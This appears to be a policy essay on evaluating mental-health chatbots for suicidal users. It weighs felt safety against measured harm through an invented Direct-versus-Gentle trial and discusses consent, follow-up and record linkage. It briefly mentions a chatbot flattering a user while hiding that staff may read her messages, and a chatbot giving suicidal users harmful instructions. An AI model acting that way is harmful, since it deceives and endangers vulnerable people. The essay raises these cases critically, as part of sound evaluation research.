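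In *Measuring outcomes in self-harm trials*, House (2020) writes that some people use self-harm to cope, and that it may be risky for them to stop before other parts of their lives have changed.

Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can accept all of this, and add coping, loneliness and contact with other people to the list, without having to count how a conversation felt. The young people wanted an accepting environment at home and at school, which a pleasant chat doesn't provide.

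### Felt safety counts because people talk and come back

A chatbot can respond only to what users tell it. If people who feel safe tell it more and return more readily, and this leads to help they would otherwise have missed, then felt safety reduces harm and companies should try to increase it.

Psychiatrists reason similarly about coercion. In *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, an interview study, Swedish psychiatrists often weighed possible damage to their relationship with the patient against the benefits of care. They rarely appealed directly to a patient's right to refuse. Some of the young people in the study by Knowles and colleagues also expected that coping better and feeling safer would reduce self-harm.

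In general medicine, *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) covered 55 studies and found that patient experience was consistently and positively linked to safety and effectiveness. There is much less evidence in mental health care. Kjøllesdal, Iversen and Ellingsen-Dalskau (2025), in *Concurrent use and association of patient-reported experience and outcome measures*, screened 618 articles and found only four studies that compared patients' experiences with their general well-being or quality of life. All four found a link, ranging from weak to strong, but they measured both at the same time, so people who already felt better may have rated their care more favorably.

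Results also depend on what researchers ask patients about. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* used data from a national audit. Patients rated their own outcomes higher where independent ratings of care were higher, but they were no more satisfied with the service.

The last step in the argument is weakest for chatbots. Petra might confide in a chatbot and return every night but never tell her sister. A company can check for this by asking users whether they held anything back and whether they have since told another person. If it also measures harm well, it doesn't need to give felt safety extra weight. The argument is most useful when the follow-up is too short to include a user's next crisis.

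### Services owe people felt safety whatever its effects

Robert Berenson, Peter Pronovost and Harlan Krumholz come close to this position in *Measure patient experience with care and patient-reported outcomes as ends in themselves* (The Health Care Blog, 2013). They point out that many patients feel disrespected even when treatment succeeds. They want health services to measure and improve patients' experiences for their own sake, alongside other outcomes, whether or not better experiences lead to better clinical results.

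As in trauma-informed practice, the argument is that a service wrongs people if it humiliates or overrides them, even if they recover.

Respect for autonomy can extend even to suicide. Mishara and Weisstub (2024), in *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies*, contrast the British helpline Samaritans, which respects a caller's right to make that decision, with American helplines, which must send help during an attempt even against the caller's will. But respecting a person doesn't always mean following the wish they express in a crisis, because overriding it may serve something else they want. *Ethical Perspectives to Guide Decision-Making* notes that many researchers have found ambivalence to be universal among suicidal people, and that a loss can make someone highly suicidal for a time.

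A chatbot can also make someone feel safe while treating them badly. If it flatters Petra and conceals that employees may read her messages, she may feel safe, but the company has wronged her. The company owes her honest and respectful treatment, and her feeling safe is only partial evidence that she received it. People who hold this position can reply that evaluators should check directly whether the chatbot told the truth about privacy, let her stop, and warned her before anyone else became involved. Evaluators should still ask Petra how she felt, because she may have noticed something they missed.

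### Felt safety as a minimum standard

A company could instead require every version to meet a minimum standard of felt safety, and then choose the one that does the least harm. Under this rule, the company would have to treat all users decently, but it could not justify harming some of them by making many others more comfortable.

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this rule for chatbots. The closest parallel is 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016), which combines "active engagement" with "active rescue", so a rescue can go ahead even if the caller objects.

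Any minimum score for felt safety is somewhat arbitrary. If a company requires 60% of users to feel safe, it would reject a version that scored 59%, even if that version prevented many more suicide attempts. The company can reduce this problem by fixing a version that scores too low rather than releasing a more harmful one. It could also base the minimum on specific bad experiences, such as feeling deceived or unable to stop, which are easier to fix than a low average.

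People who have been suicidal should help set the minimum and choose the questions. *Reinventing the evaluation wheel* describes how people with this experience worked with researchers and service managers on an evaluation of alternatives to emergency departments. Workshop participants asked for measures that were brief, engaging and easy to use.

### A direct version and a gentle one

Suppose a company uses a chatbot called Direct, which asks users about suicide and repeatedly brings up whom they could tell. The company is considering replacing it with Gentle, which lets the user lead. In this invented example, researchers randomly assign 4,000 distressed users to each chatbot and reach all of them two weeks later, including those who have stopped using it. Harm means any self-harm, including suicide attempts.

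| | Direct | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Came to harm within two weeks (95% confidence interval) | 8.0% (7.2% to 8.8%) | 9.0% (8.1% to 9.9%) |
| Felt safe at the end of the chat | 62% | 81% |
| Stopped using the chatbot within two weeks | 30% | 12% |

The best estimate is that Gentle leads to 10 more cases of harm per 1,000 users, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 fewer to 22 more. If the researchers had no reason beforehand to expect either version to be safer, there is about a 95% chance that Gentle is more harmful.

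| Position | Choice |
|---|---|
| Only outcomes count | Direct |
| Felt safety counts because people talk and come back | Direct, unless staying with Gentle prevents enough later harm |
| Services owe people felt safety whatever its effects | Gentle, if the added harm is an acceptable price |
| Felt safety is a minimum standard, set here at 60% | Direct |

Gentle keeps 180 more of every 1,000 users. To make up for 10 additional cases of harm, staying would have to prevent later harm to 10 of those 180 people. If 9% of them would otherwise come to harm in their next crisis, staying would have to reduce that harm by more than 60%. Gentle is unlikely to achieve this in one crisis, though a smaller benefit could add up over several.

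Gentle also makes 190 more people per 1,000 feel safe, or 19 for each additional case of harm. Someone who values felt safety for its own sake has to decide whether that gain is worth the additional harm. Choosing either version implies a judgment about this, even if no one puts a number on it.

If the minimum were 70%, Direct would fail, but that wouldn't make Gentle acceptable. The company would have to make Direct less uncomfortable without losing whatever makes it safer. The main advantage of a minimum standard is that it protects users from bad treatment without letting high ratings offset self-harm. It is probably the best of the four rules for deciding what to release, provided the company sets the minimum before it sees the results.

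The trial has not shown that the two versions are equally safe, even though the confidence interval for the difference in harm includes zero. An analyst who follows the common habit of reporting this as "no significant difference in harm" could also reach the wrong answer by choosing Gentle for its ratings.

### Asking when the chat ends

A workable evaluation could start by asking users three short questions at the end of a conversation: how strongly they intend to act on any suicidal thoughts, whether there was anything they wanted to say but didn't, and how satisfied they are. Intent is included because it predicted later suicidality among crisis-line callers. Manary and colleagues recommend asking about a specific interaction soon after it happens, and about what took place rather than general feelings.

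These questions are easy to ask, but many people will close the app without answering. An answer that shows strong intent also needs a response, whatever the hour. The company should decide on that response in advance and tell users what it is before they answer, since some will hide their intent if they fear a visit from the police.

*Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a review of the practical and ethical issues, argues that researchers can do suicide research safely. It describes the worry that taking part could itself make someone suicidal as a myth.

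Crisis services already ask similar questions. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022), 756 visitors to a Dutch chat service answered questions about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors before and after the chat. Some of the telephone studies that Spahn and colleagues reviewed used items from a standard scale of suicide risk. A chatbot company that randomly assigns users to different versions could skip the questions before the chat. The results would be somewhat less precise, but people in crisis would have one less form to fill in.

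### Following up after two weeks

About two weeks after the conversation, researchers could ask whether the user has had suicidal thoughts, hurt themselves, told anyone or kept an appointment. In one Lifeline study that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed, interviews took place an average of 14 days after the call, with a range of 3 to 72 days.

The survey costs little compared with the trained staff who must respond if someone reports being in danger. A survey notification that mentions suicide could also reveal to a partner or parent something the user had told only the chatbot. Users should therefore choose how researchers contact them, and the notification should use neutral wording.

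Written questions may be easier on people than interviews. Ajmani and colleagues chose a written survey partly because earlier research suggested that writing about trauma is less distressing than talking about it, and because a survey is easier to abandon than an interview. In *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care*, a feasibility trial in emergency departments, patients were emailed a short survey about self-harm every month for six months, designed by a panel of people with relevant experience.

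### Counting people who left or did not reply

Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each version, including those who left after one message. They should also report how many people they could not reach, because those people may be in more danger.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock encountered this problem in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, a trial on the peer-support app Koko published in 2019. They sent a follow-up survey after only five hours, and 41.3% of users in crisis responded. Among responders, 45.8% had been at high risk, compared with 50.6% of nonresponders. The difference could be due to chance, but counting only responders would have understated the share at high risk, which was about 48.6% overall.

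Repeated reminders might reach more people, but they would also harass someone who had chosen to leave. A reasonable compromise is to send everyone one reminder, then try harder to reach a small random sample of those who still haven't replied, within a limit that users agree to beforehand. This takes staff time, but it gives some idea of how the people who don't reply are doing.

### Randomising the release

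Companies often change their chatbots. A company that first releases a new version to a random half of its users can compare the two groups before releasing that version to everyone. But the other half may have to wait for an improvement, and the company must run two versions at once.

The Koko trial shows that evaluations can measure outcomes for people in crisis. Over six weeks in 2017, Koko randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its software, using a tool built mainly to test features such as colour schemes. Software and human moderators later identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. In one version, users who said they were unlikely to use those services could also choose a reason and read a short reply, for example that police visits were rare. Among those who answered the follow-up, users assigned to that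 version were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service.

The trial was easier to justify because nobody in it lost access to the list. Denying some people help to create a comparison group would be much harder to defend. But the users had agreed only to terms and conditions that allowed Koko to collect their posts and share them for research. Koko didn't record ages, and users in a separate survey averaged 18, so many participants were probably children. One of the three researchers had co-founded Koko.

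A company running a trial to compare versions of its chatbot could ask for consent in plain language when someone opens an account, rather than during a crisis. An independent ethics committee should approve the trial, and people outside the company should monitor the results and be able to stop it. Consent for under-18s is harder, since asking a parent could reveal that a child is in distress. The trial should go ahead only if experts are unsure which version is safer. If they already have good reason to think that one is dangerous, the company should not assign anyone to it.

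Researchers have run smaller trials with people who knew they were taking part. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* (Allan, Khazem and colleagues) randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single-session interventions, one of which used chat. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) was a randomised test of a short intervention built into social media. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare how readily chatbots agree with users and how they end difficult conversations, instead of assuming that any setting is safe.

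### Linking conversations to health records

Health records can capture some of what the two-week survey misses, but they can't replace it. House notes that many episodes of self-harm never lead to a hospital visit, and that 75% to 80% of people who go to hospital after self-harm do not repeat it within a year.

Linking chatbot conversations to medical records is slow and expensive, and it requires identifying details that many users have never given. Users who agree to the linking may also differ from those who refuse. Morrin recommends collecting as little data as possible, storing identities separately and restricting access to secure research environments. The chatbot company should not receive anyone's medical records. An independent body could match the data and give researchers a version without names.

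For the Australian study *Suicide among those who use mental health services*, a linkage centre in Victoria removed names and dates of birth from records of mental health care and suicides before researchers received them. An ethics committee waived consent because there were too many people to ask, the data no longer identified them and the risk to privacy was low. A chatbot company would have a weaker case for a waiver because it can easily ask its users, and few of them expect anyone to compare their private chats with their hospital records.

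Removing names is also not enough to make people anonymous. *Harnessing national data systems to understand circumstances surrounding veteran suicide* matched 89.2% of US veterans' death records in one database with records in another, using details such as age, sex, date of death and first initial. This helps researchers who want to link records, but it also shows that they need only a few details to do so.

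Crisis Text Line faced public concern for passing users' data to a for-profit partner. It had disclosed the practice, but in a long document that many users probably never read. A chatbot company should therefore ask for consent to record linkage separately from its terms of service, and let users withdraw that consent later.

### Reporting the results separately

If researchers combine feelings and outcomes into one score, a large improvement in ratings can hide an increase in harm. Suppose an evaluator averages the share of users who felt safe and the share who avoided harm. Direct scores 77 and Gentle scores 86, so Gentle appears much better, even though 40 more of its 4,000 users hurt themselves.

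Publishing separate figures for felt safety and harm reduction takes almost no extra work, but companies may quote only the more flattering one. They should report both in the same table, with confidence intervals and the share of people researchers did not reach. If few users took part, researchers should also avoid dividing the results into groups so small that a participant could be recognised.

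The emergency-department trial separately measured hospital visits for self-harm, patients' own reports of self-harm and their ratings of the relationship with staff. A University of Illinois Chicago summary of the trial with 51 adolescents also reports acceptability and outcomes separately. According to the summary, participants found all three interventions acceptable, and at follow-up about 40% no longer had suicidal thoughts in the past week.

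A single case can also include both a lapse and a benefit. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, the user whose urge to self-harm went away without a referral had received crisis resources a week earlier and left warm feedback. The missing referral and the user's relief are both worth recording because neither cancels out the other.

### When outcome data are missing

Most chatbot companies have no outcome data yet, and they should not treat high ratings as a substitute. Until they have that data, they can look at whether users held back, how strong users' intent was at the end of the conversation, and whether users told another person. They can also release a change to a small share of users first and set a date for reporting what happened. Meanwhile, they should describe the change's effect on harm as unknown.

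The company should bear the burden of proof, because it chooses the change, stands to profit from it and controls most of the records. If it wants to replace Direct with Gentle, it should show that Gentle doesn't increase harm by more than a small amount set in advance, such as half a percentage point. The invented trial fails this test, because harm could be 2.2 points higher with Gentle. If the two versions were equally safe, the company would need about 46,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of passing. The largest companies could recruit that many, but a small developer would have to pool its data with others or make a more modest claim.

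Setting the burden of proof too high could also cause harm. If companies have to prove that every supportive reply is safe but can refuse to discuss suicide without proving anything, they will refuse more often. A new restriction can drive people away, so it needs evidence too. But when a danger is known and serious, such as a chatbot giving suicidal users harmful instructions, the company should fix it immediately and study the side effects afterwards.

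Critics who want to ban chatbots from giving emotional support should also provide some evidence, because a ban would take that support away from people who may have no one else to talk to when they need it. But critics can't produce figures that only the company has. If a company could collect outcome data and chooses not to, a regulator should not count the lack of evidence of harm in the company's favour.
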